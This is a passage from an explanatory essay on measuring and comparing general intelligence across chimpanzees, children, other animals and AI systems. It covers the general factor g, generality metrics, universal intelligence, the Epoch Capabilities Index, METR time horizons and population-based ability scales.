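|---|---|
| Human testers | Orangutans that are more interested in people solve more problems. |
| Motivation | Marmosets did worse on an easy memory test at the end of a long series than at the start. |
| Rearing | Chimpanzees from impoverished surroundings are worse at adjusting when the rewarded choice changes. |
| Toddlers standing in for adults | Children and chimpanzees can match at one age, even if adults of the two species are far apart. |
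| Tasks chosen by humans | Chimpanzees find hidden food more often when the tester competes for it than when she tries to help. |

Human testers are a particular worry because the children were tested by their own species and the apes were not. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no evidence that a human partner made a significant difference. They also measured how readily each subject approached unfamiliar people and objects. The apes were bolder than the children, and bolder apes did no better on the social tasks. This is good evidence that the apes weren't simply nervous, but a relaxed ape could still find human gestures hard to read.

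The choice of tasks is harder to defend. Herrmann and her colleagues say they based the battery on problems primates face in the wild, but they admit they chose the social tasks for their relevance to human culture. They also note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. People have bred dogs to live with humans, so the social tasks may partly measure how well an animal is suited to human company. A battery based on chimpanzee social life might have produced a smaller gap or reversed it.

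Rearing and motivation may have only a small effect on scores. Chimpanzees raised by their mothers and those raised by people in nurseries did equally well on 13 of the 16 tasks. When researchers retested some chimpanzees on 13 of the tasks two years later, the results were fairly stable overall, so the scores reflect more than each animal's mood on the day. Schubiger and colleagues conclude that such factors cause only minor errors if researchers control for them properly, especially by making sure that the animal is paying attention. They still want researchers to validate the tasks and redesign some of them, because a task can produce stable scores without measuring the ability it is meant to test.

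### Chimpanzees that change their minds

The battery may also have underrated chimpanzees on the noise task. They chose the rattling cup only 61% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. One of the two sanctuaries that supplied those chimpanzees was Ngamba Island in Uganda. But in a 2025 study in *Science*, chimpanzees from the same sanctuary used sounds as evidence and weighed them against what they could see.

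ThePrint's *AI thinks it’s smart. Chimps may beg to differ* describes experiments in which chimpanzees chose between two canisters after either seeing a treat through a window or hearing something move when an experimenter shook a canister. The experimenters then added, removed or changed evidence and let the chimpanzees choose again. In one experiment, what had looked like fruit turned out to be a picture. The chimpanzees discounted it and used weaker clues they remembered from earlier to find the food.

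The psychologist Alison Gopnik says that many animals update their beliefs by learning. But she says these chimpanzees were weighing new evidence against remembered evidence, which requires some awareness of what they do and don't know. Brian Hare, who worked on the 2007 study, called it "the strongest evidence yet that we share the planet with another rational being". Each part of the study used only 15 to 23 chimpanzees, all volunteers, so the typical chimpanzee may do less well. The finding weakens the old view that only humans reason, but it doesn't measure how much better humans are at it.

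### How big the gap is

On the battery, differences between the three species accounted for 72% of the variation in social scores but only 14% in physical scores, where orangutans scored below the other two. These results suggest that children aged two and a half overlap heavily with chimpanzees in dealing with objects but are far ahead in learning from a human demonstrator. It is unclear how much of that lead would remain with a chimpanzee demonstrator.

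The wider argument is about the gap between adults of different species, and the battery is badly suited to measuring it. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. Schmitt and colleagues would like to see how adult humans score, but most adults would probably get nearly everything right. Since chimpanzees score 68% in the physical domain, the battery could show a gap of at most 32 percentage points there, however much more capable the humans were.

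## Whether there is one general capability to measure

Toddlers tied with chimpanzees on the battery's physical tasks but were far ahead on its social ones, and neither result alone measures the overall gap. A single figure for the gap between two minds makes sense only if each mind's abilities can be summarized in one number. The main reason to think they can is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor, g, explains it.

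### How to extract a general factor

Suppose a few hundred people take four tests, with the made-up results below. The first four columns of numbers give the correlation between each pair of tests, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shapes | Memory | Loading | Loading squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 64% |
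| Arithmetic | 0.48 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 36% |
| Shapes | 0.48 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 36% |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |

A test's loading is its correlation with the general factor. If the factor is the only thing the tests have in common, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings, so we can calculate the loadings from the correlations. For vocabulary, the squared loading is 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.64, which makes the loading 0.8. Using memory instead of shapes gives the same answer, 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64. With real data the answers differ a little, so software finds the loadings that fit best.

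A test's squared loading is the share of the variance (a measure of how widely scores spread) in its scores that the factor accounts for. These shares average 40% across the four tests. So "40% of the variance" means that if we knew where everyone stood on the factor, we could predict 40% of the variation in their scores. The other 60% comes from skills specific to one test and from luck on the day. The 40% describes differences between people, not how much of any one person's mind is general.

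Published percentages are hard to compare because researchers calculate them differently. Many use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variation, including variation specific to one test. For the table above, it would give 54%. Even if the four tests were completely unrelated, the first component would capture at least 25%. Other researchers report a share of only the variance that the tests have in common, which would be 100% here.

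### Why mental tests correlate

In people, the first component typically captures 40–60% of the variance in test scores, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Different test batteries also yield nearly the same factor, with correlations above 0.95. This is strong evidence for a statistical regularity, but Krakauer stresses that it doesn't show that any single thing in the head causes the regularity.

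Spearman thought there was a single cause, a kind of mental energy. Later candidates include the speed of mental processing and the efficiency of a particular brain network. If one of them is right, a person with more of it should be better at nearly everything.

A rival theory, called mutualism, is that skills help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more arithmetic from books, and a child with a good memory picks up words faster. Abilities that started out unrelated would then become correlated without any common cause.

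The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed another explanation for the general factor in 1916. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small independent processes and each test uses a random 400 of them. Any two tests will share about 160 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 160/400, or 0.4. A general factor appears even though no process contributes to every test. Process overlap theory, a modern relative, gives a larger role to a few processes, such as attention, that many tests need and that can limit performance on all of them.

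All these theories predict that people's scores on different tests will correlate positively, so finding a general factor can't show which theory is right. But they have very different implications for other minds. If one resource drives performance on all the tests, we could perhaps rank a chimpanzee or an AI system by how much of it each has. If the correlations come from how children learn, or from which processes the tests happen to share, a mind that develops differently could have almost any mix of strengths.

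### General factors in animals

The best-known animal results come from mice. Louis Matzel and his colleagues gave mice five learning tasks, and in several experiments one factor accounted for 38–43% of the variance (reported in Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024, *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*). This looks a lot like the human figure. But in *A Modular Mind?* (2012), Amici, Barney and colleagues object that the tasks in such mouse studies are basically all spatial, and they argue that similar tests will naturally correlate.

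Broader sets of tests have usually produced weaker factors. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues tested 22 cotton-top tamarins (small South American monkeys) on 11 tasks, including reaching around a barrier, telling quantities apart and extracting food from a puzzle. Every task loaded positively on a general factor, but the loadings ranged only from 0.25 to 0.54. The average of the squared loadings means the factor explains about 13% of the variance.

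Flaim and Blaisdell's own study tested 22 pigeons on matching pictures, remembering colours, relearning which choice earned food, and reaction time. Not all the measures correlated positively: reaction time had a correlation of −0.49 with one measure of memory. When the researchers left reaction time out, the first component accounted for 44–45% of the variance. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the first component would account for at least 25% even if the four measures were unrelated, and two of the four came from the same memory task.

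The evidence from dogs is better. In *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024) tested 129 dogs on seven tasks and found two groups of abilities, problem solving and learning, with a general factor above them. The factor explained 30% of the common variance, after the researchers dropped two measures that didn't load on it. Dogs with higher scores on the factor also learned faster in a separate experiment, so it predicted performance outside the seven tasks.

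The choice of tests can determine whether a study finds a general factor. In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) gave nine tasks to 31 young pheasants and found no significant general factor. When they analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks, 14 sets produced a significant factor, which explained 28–35% of the variance, so a researcher who had used only one of those 14 sets could have concluded that pheasants have general intelligence.

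The meta-analysis *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier et al., 2020) pooled 555 correlations between cognitive measures and found an average of 0.185. If every pair of tests correlated at that level, a general factor would account for 18.5% of the variance. So animals probably have something like a general factor, but it is much weaker than the human one. Some of the difference may be noise, since animal tests are often short and unreliable.

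### Differences between species

All of that concerns individuals within one species. For a gap between species, it matters whether species that do well on one kind of task also do well on the rest. That could be true even if individuals within each species show no such pattern.

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) found a single general capability across primate species. They compared 62 species by how often scientists had reported behaviour such as tool use, innovation, social learning and deception, and one factor explained over 65% of the variance. Species' scores on that factor also agreed with the ranking that Deaner's team had derived from laboratory tests. Banerjee and colleagues note that in Deaner's data, when two groups of primates were compared on a given task, the group that ranked higher overall did better 85% of the time. For two individual tamarins the figure was 64.5%, compared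 with 50% by chance.

Amici and colleagues got a more mixed result when they tested 99 apes and monkeys from seven species on 17 tasks in four domains: self-control, memory, following hidden food as it moved, and choosing which cloth or string to pull to get food. Overall differences between species explained 17% of the variance, differences specific to one domain explained another 17%, and the rest was error. Spider monkeys were the best at choosing what to pull, orangutans had the most self-control, and apes did not consistently outperform monkeys.

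Part of the disagreement comes from averaging. Reader's team used totals for whole species, which smooth out the noise in individual behaviour and make any factor look larger. But when Amici and colleagues switched to species averages, the domain-specific share rose to 32% and the general share only to 24%, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. They suggest the choice of tasks matters too, because Deaner's data included tool use, which favours great apes. They also warn that separate abilities may have evolved together. A single number therefore gives a rough ranking of primates but hides some reversals in that ranking.

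### General factors in AI

Language models have a much stronger general factor than people or animals. In a study by Ilić and Gignac (2024), it accounted for about 66% of the variance among 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed leading models' results on 12 benchmarks as of July 2026. The 96 configurations included some models at more than one effort setting. The first principal component captured 79% of the variance, and every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. Composite scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index rely on this pattern.

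Zhu also checked how much a single number leaves out, using four of the benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. A plain average of a model's other scores predicted 77% of the variation on these four, and a three-factor description predicted 81%. So one number captures most of the differences between current models, though there is a small amount of real structure beyond it.

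Krakauer suspects that the general factor is splitting into several. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The later group contained only four models, though, and Zhu's larger and newer sample still has one dominant factor.

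AI researchers often pool small models with large ones and old models with new ones, which can explain much of the general factor's strength. Similarly, if a psychologist gave the same tests to everyone aged 3 to 18, nearly all abilities would rise with age and the general factor would be very large. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a dominant factor that looked like a proxy for model size. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

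Developers of the leading models mostly don't disclose how large the models are, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. Removing its effect cut the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall of 33 percentage points.

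The correlations that remain may reflect shared training. Different companies train their models on much of the same internet text and try to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Two unrelated abilities can improve together because the same engineers worked on both.

The capability is still real, since a larger model that is better at law and chemistry really is better at both. But the factor describes what happens when people scale up one kind of system on one kind of data. It gives little reason to expect the same correlations in an AI built another way, let alone in a comparison that also includes humans and chimpanzees.

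### A general factor does not make an agent general

A general factor describes differences within a population. A thousand identical copies of a very versatile system would have no general factor, because there would be no differences to explain. A group of models could also have a strong general factor even if all of them were very bad at the same thing.

Language models have come close to the second case. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also gave ten models, most of them from 2025, tests from clinical psychology. In one test, the test-taker must search a set of boxes without repeating earlier choices. Many models did badly when they saw the boxes as a picture, although people found this easy. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 in one condition with only the picture, and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of it.

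To measure generality in a single agent, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, start from the difficulty of tasks. They call an agent fully general if it solves every kind of task up to some level of difficulty. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves. Then

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

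spread S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality = 1 / S

Both integrals run over all difficulties from zero upwards. Capability is the area under the agent's success curve. Spread grows when the agent solves some hard tasks but misses easier ones. An agent that solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it has zero spread and infinite generality.

Two hypothetical agents face equal numbers of verbal and spatial problems, with difficulties from 0 to 10. One is a specialist that solves every verbal problem and no spatial ones. The other is a generalist that solves all the easy problems of both kinds, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones.

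| | Difficulty 0–4 | Difficulty 4–6 | Difficulty 6–10 | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Generalist | 100% | 50% | 0% | 5 | 1 | 1 |

If problems are spread evenly across difficulty levels, both agents score 50%. The gap between their capabilities is then zero, even though they would be useful for quite different jobs.

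The measure can detect generality that factor analysis misses. When 496 people solved 23 mazes, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, but some individuals were very general by this measure. On a test of completing letter sequences, two simple programs that looked for arithmetic patterns were highly capable but less general than most people. They solved some difficult sequences but missed easy ones that followed a different kind of rule.

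An agent that fails half of all tasks at random gets the same generality score as the specialist, so the measure doesn't distinguish narrowness from unreliability. The score also depends on how researchers define difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied two definitions to 419 programs that classify iris flowers, and a different program was the most general under each.

### Universal intelligence and its weights

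Could we define general ability without testing a population at all? The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to do this in 2007. They boiled down about 70 definitions of intelligence to the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, recount. Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

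Here π is the agent, Υ(π) is its universal intelligence, and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

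Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. A deeper objection is that the weights depend on the programming language, and no language is the correct one. If an environment takes 10 bits to describe in one language and 20 in another, its weight falls from 1/1,024 to about one in a million. Hutter himself, with Jan Leike, showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a suitable choice of language can bring any computable agent as close as you like to the top score, and they concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

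Giving every environment equal weight would avoid that choice but make the measure useless. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s. Suppose an agent sees three binary digits and has to guess the fourth. Whatever the first three are, one possible sequence continues with 0 and another with 1. Averaged over all 16 sequences, every method of guessing is right half the time, so looking for patterns works no better than always guessing 0. The theorems extend this to learning and optimization in general, showing that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems.

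The standard reply is that real problems have structure. Nearly all logically possible problems are patternless, like predicting coin tosses, but nobody needs to solve those. An agent that is good at finding structure can therefore beat another on every real problem without violating any theorem. Even on this view, "general" always means general over some range of tasks. Dhar and colleagues accept this and recommend dropping intelligence as a target. They would measure average performance over a stated, varied set of tasks, and change the set as people's uses for AI change.

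### Skill or the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, even across a wide range of tasks, because a developer can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or hand-written rules. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Very roughly, a system counts as more intelligent if it reaches a given skill on unfamiliar tasks from less prior knowledge and less experience. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same chess rating, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent in this sense.

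Chollet's own test, ARC, consists of puzzles with small coloured grids. The solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. One model can score higher than another on ARC without being more useful. Dhar and colleagues found that models with higher ARC scores did not necessarily do better on LMArena, where users vote for the answers they prefer.

The definition is awkward to apply to both humans and AI. An adult has decades of experience and a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and it isn't obvious how much of either to count against the human. A language model started from random numbers but was trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Efficiency is also only part of what matters for power. A system that needed a million textbooks to learn chemistry can do just as much with the chemistry as one that needed ten. Its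 inefficiency would matter on a problem with little data to learn from, such as facing a new kind of opponent.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, who had led AI research at Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialized and seems general to us only because we can't conceive of the problems we are unable to solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system must specialize to some extent, because of the no free lunch theorem. But he said that brains are extremely general, since with enough time, memory and data they could in principle learn anything computable.

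LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and supported his side with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into "yes" and "no". A brain with 10^14 connections, at 32 bits each, could implement only a vanishingly small fraction of those ways of sorting.

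The calculation is correct, but it repeats the no-free-lunch argument. Nearly all of those ways of sorting images are random lists that nobody would want to learn. Hassabis's argument has the opposite weakness, because it relies on what a brain could learn with unlimited time, which is a poor guide to what it can do in practice. A person with enough paper could carry out a chess program's calculations by hand, but far too slowly to play a timed game.

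LeCun's more useful claim was that people are terribly inefficient at most computational problems, and he gave chess as an example. If he is right, there is a lot of room to outperform people at many tasks.

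## Placing AI systems and people on one scale

One number captures most of the differences between current language models, so researchers can place the models on a single scale. The best-known such scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, but it doesn't include people. Researchers comparing AI with people have mostly measured tasks either by how long they take a skilled person or by what share of the world's population could do them.

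### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single test can compare an early language model with a recent one, because it would be far too hard for the first or far too easy for the second. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead links different tests through models that took more than one. If models A and B took an easy test, and B and C took a hard one, B's results link the two tests, so A can be compared with C.

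They used only models with scores on at least four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). This left 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairings. They then fitted the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. This is Rasch's curve with a whole benchmark in place of a single item, and with a slope that can differ between benchmarks. Software adjusts all the values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

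The fit gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 is 0.5 below the difficulty, so α(C − D) is −2 and the predicted score is 12%. GPT-5 is 0.55 above it, so α(C − D) is 2.2 and the predicted score is 90%. On WinoGrande, an old test of common sense with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the formula predicts 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. The same capability gap of 1.05 units therefore produces a predicted difference of 78 percentage points on one benchmark and 10 on the other.

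WinoGrande's difficulty and slope are round numbers because Ho and colleagues chose them. If we added 5 to every capability and every difficulty, C − D would stay the same, and so would every predicted score. Doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope would also leave the predictions unchanged. The data don't determine where zero is or how big a unit is, so researchers have to choose both. In Stevens's terms, this is at best an interval scale.

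Ratios on this scale are therefore meaningless. GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4 scores 1.60, a ratio of 1.7. If the zero were set at Claude 2's score of 1.40, the two models would score 1.25 and 0.20, a ratio of more than six. The published index uses larger numbers, with GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. Its 24-point lead over GPT-5 is about three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9), but it does not mean that Claude Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable than GPT-5.

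Even that statement depends on the assumed curve. We could stretch the top of the scale, bend the curve to compensate, and fit the same scores equally well, so a one-point difference near 170 may not represent the same difference in capability as one near 130.

### Where the single number fails

The formula predicts scores fairly well, explaining 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Some of its errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and the Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimize for different things. A model that ranks slightly higher on the overall scale can easily be worse at a particular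 job.

Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also unreliable. When nearly every model fails a benchmark, all its scores are on the flat bottom part of the curve, and the fit tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty.

In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) pooled results for 745 AI agents (each a model plus the software that lets it act) on 11,891 tasks and calculated capability scores from them. This provides a partly independent check on the ECI, and the two rankings of models had a correlation of 0.84. Agents scored close to the maximum on tests of choosing and calling the right software tool, were improving fastest at programming, and had the most trouble with professional office work.

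Some of that trouble may come from how benchmarks are scored. One legal benchmark in the collection has about 60 checks per task and counts a task as complete only if the agent passes every check. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each check would complete fewer than 5% of the tasks.

### Measuring AI in human time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit called the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task.

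The method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, begins with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade automatically. METR hires professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve for each agent:

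log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

Every doubling of the human time lowers the log-odds by b. The 50% horizon is the time at which the log-odds are zero.

For example, an agent with a horizon of two hours and a b of 0.6 would succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, so it would look a fifth as capable to someone who needs that success rate.

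METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people that long. GPT-5's own working time is a separate measure, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. GPT-5's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

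Ho and colleagues linked the two scales by comparing capabilities with METR's results for the same models. Their conversion is

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The conversion gives a horizon of just under 4 minutes for GPT-4, which matches the measured value, and about three hours for GPT-5, which is a bit longer than measured. Across models, the conversion explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

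A gap of 0.2 units multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.2), or about 2.1. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another, so models that looked nearly tied in these units could have horizons that differ by a factor of two. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to a factor of 48.

The choice of scale also affects whether AI progress looks linear or exponential, and neither picture is wrong. The best models gained about 0.55 capability units a year, which is a straight line on a graph. When those units are converted to horizons, the same gain becomes exponential growth of more than sevenfold a year.

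### Doubts about the horizon

In METR's original data, the length of tasks that AI models could complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated these measurements for METR in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

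Long tasks are the weakest part of the method, because they are expensive to time. At the start of 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and used estimates for the rest. By May it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable with that set of tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but their human times are also estimates. Small choices in the analysis also affect the results more as models approach the limit of the tasks. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

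ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis under different assumptions to test how much uncertainty in the human times matters. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the ordinary difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR's results are therefore good evidence of how fast AI is improving, but weaker evidence of how it compares with people.

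Equal ratios of time may also not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task was for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The rule that 0.2 capability units doubles the horizon is an average over ranges where doubling is easier and ranges where it is harder.

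A bigger concern is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and automatic grading. METR says agents do worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from ECI scores with what OpenAI and Google reported about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

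Impossible tasks could account for part of this. If more than a fifth of the jobs staff give an agent can't be done as described, no agent could reach an 80% success rate at any task length. A 50% success rate is less sensitive to this, and the discrepancy there seems smaller but still large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts their horizon on real research at a few hours, while GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about a work week.

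Judgment is even harder to place on the scale. METR's November update included tasks without a checkable answer. Models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Which people count as "human level"

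An AI's time horizon depends on whose completion times it is measured against. METR's testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. If a task takes them two hours and a beginner two days, then an AI with a two-hour horizon measured against the testers has a two-day horizon measured against the beginner. But METR's testers start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire. Someone who already knew it would finish sooner, so the AI's horizon measured against that person would be shorter.

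The same problem affects percentage scores. Romero and colleagues cite GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts average about 70% and leading models had reached 85–88%. Experts taking such a test answer questions in their own field, so the models scored above a level that few people reach in even one field, and did so in every field on the test.

In medicine, Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that an AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. The physicians were generalists, whereas many of these patients would see a specialist in a real hospital. A team of specialists would be a more demanding comparison.

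Researchers can also choose the wrong AI. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined more than 12,000 papers that evaluated language models. The median paper used models 10.45 ECI points behind the best one available at the time, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The gap was 3.5 points in the 746 papers that gave their test dates, so part of the larger figure may come from guessing the dates of the others. Researchers can conclude that "AI" is below "human level" because they compared an old model with unusually able people, or above it because they compared a newer model with less able people.

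### A scale based on the world's population

One way to place AI systems and people on the same scale is to rate the tasks instead of the test-takers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, a set of scales that rate each question on 18 demands. Eleven are mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and paying attention, and five are kinds of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how much work it involves.

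Each demand has levels from 0 (none) to 5 and above. In one puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

A language model applied the written criteria to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks. The researchers derive an AI system's profile from how its success falls as each demand rises. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, they would predict failure because the second ability is two levels too low and the system's strength on the third scale doesn't make up for it.

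The separate scale for the amount of work is useful because test designers often make a test harder by making it longer. Getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't require better arithmetic. A profile also has an advantage over the ECI because it doesn't depend on which other AI systems took the test.

ADeLe's levels did not originally come from human results. The rule of thumb was that each level up should cut the number of people who succeed by a factor of ten. Romero and colleagues set out to check this against the whole world's population, using the definition

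level = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of people who would succeed and B is the base, the factor by which p falls with each level. With B = 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and one that one person in 10,000 can answer is at level 4. With B = 3.17, the one-in-100 question is already at level 4. "Level 4" could therefore mean an ability a hundred times rarer on one scale than on another.

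That smaller base is the one they found for conceptualisation, which is roughly the ability to form new concepts and abstractions. The bases varied widely:

| Demand | Base B | Of 100 people who succeed at one level, how many succeed at the next |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (amount of work) | 31.95 | 3 |
| Attention | 17.19 | 6 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.70 | 15 |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | 20 |
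| Conceptualisation | 3.17 | 32 |
| Atypicality (how unusual the question is) | 2.99 | 33 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.74 | 57 |
| Comprehension | 1.60 | 63 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 79 |

An AI two levels ahead of a person in knowledge can do things that about one in 26 people at that person's level could do. A two-level lead in comprehension is much smaller, and about two in five of them could match it. Once the scales were comparable, Romero and colleagues found that current AI's lead over people was largest in knowledge.

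The idea is sound, but the numbers in the table are rough because nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues instead asked language models to estimate how such a sample would do. For instance, 19% of the 15-year-olds in an international study could work out a man's walking speed from a formula. The model had to estimate what share of everyone alive could do the same, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and illness.

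To test the method, the researchers had models predict a whole sample's results from those of one subgroup. On a set of reasoning tests, the models' typical error was 3–4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for simply assuming that the whole sample did as well as the subgroup. On school mathematics and science tests, the models were off by 12–16 points, no real improvement on the simple assumption's 13. The models did especially badly for Singapore, South Korea, Finland and Egypt, among other countries. Extrapolating to the whole world is harder than extrapolating from a subgroup to its sample.

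Some of the fitted values are also hard to believe. The line for spatial reasoning implies that fewer than 3% of people could answer a level 1 question, which is supposed to be easy. For understanding other minds, the estimated success rate rose with difficulty, which Romero and colleagues attribute to having too few hard questions.

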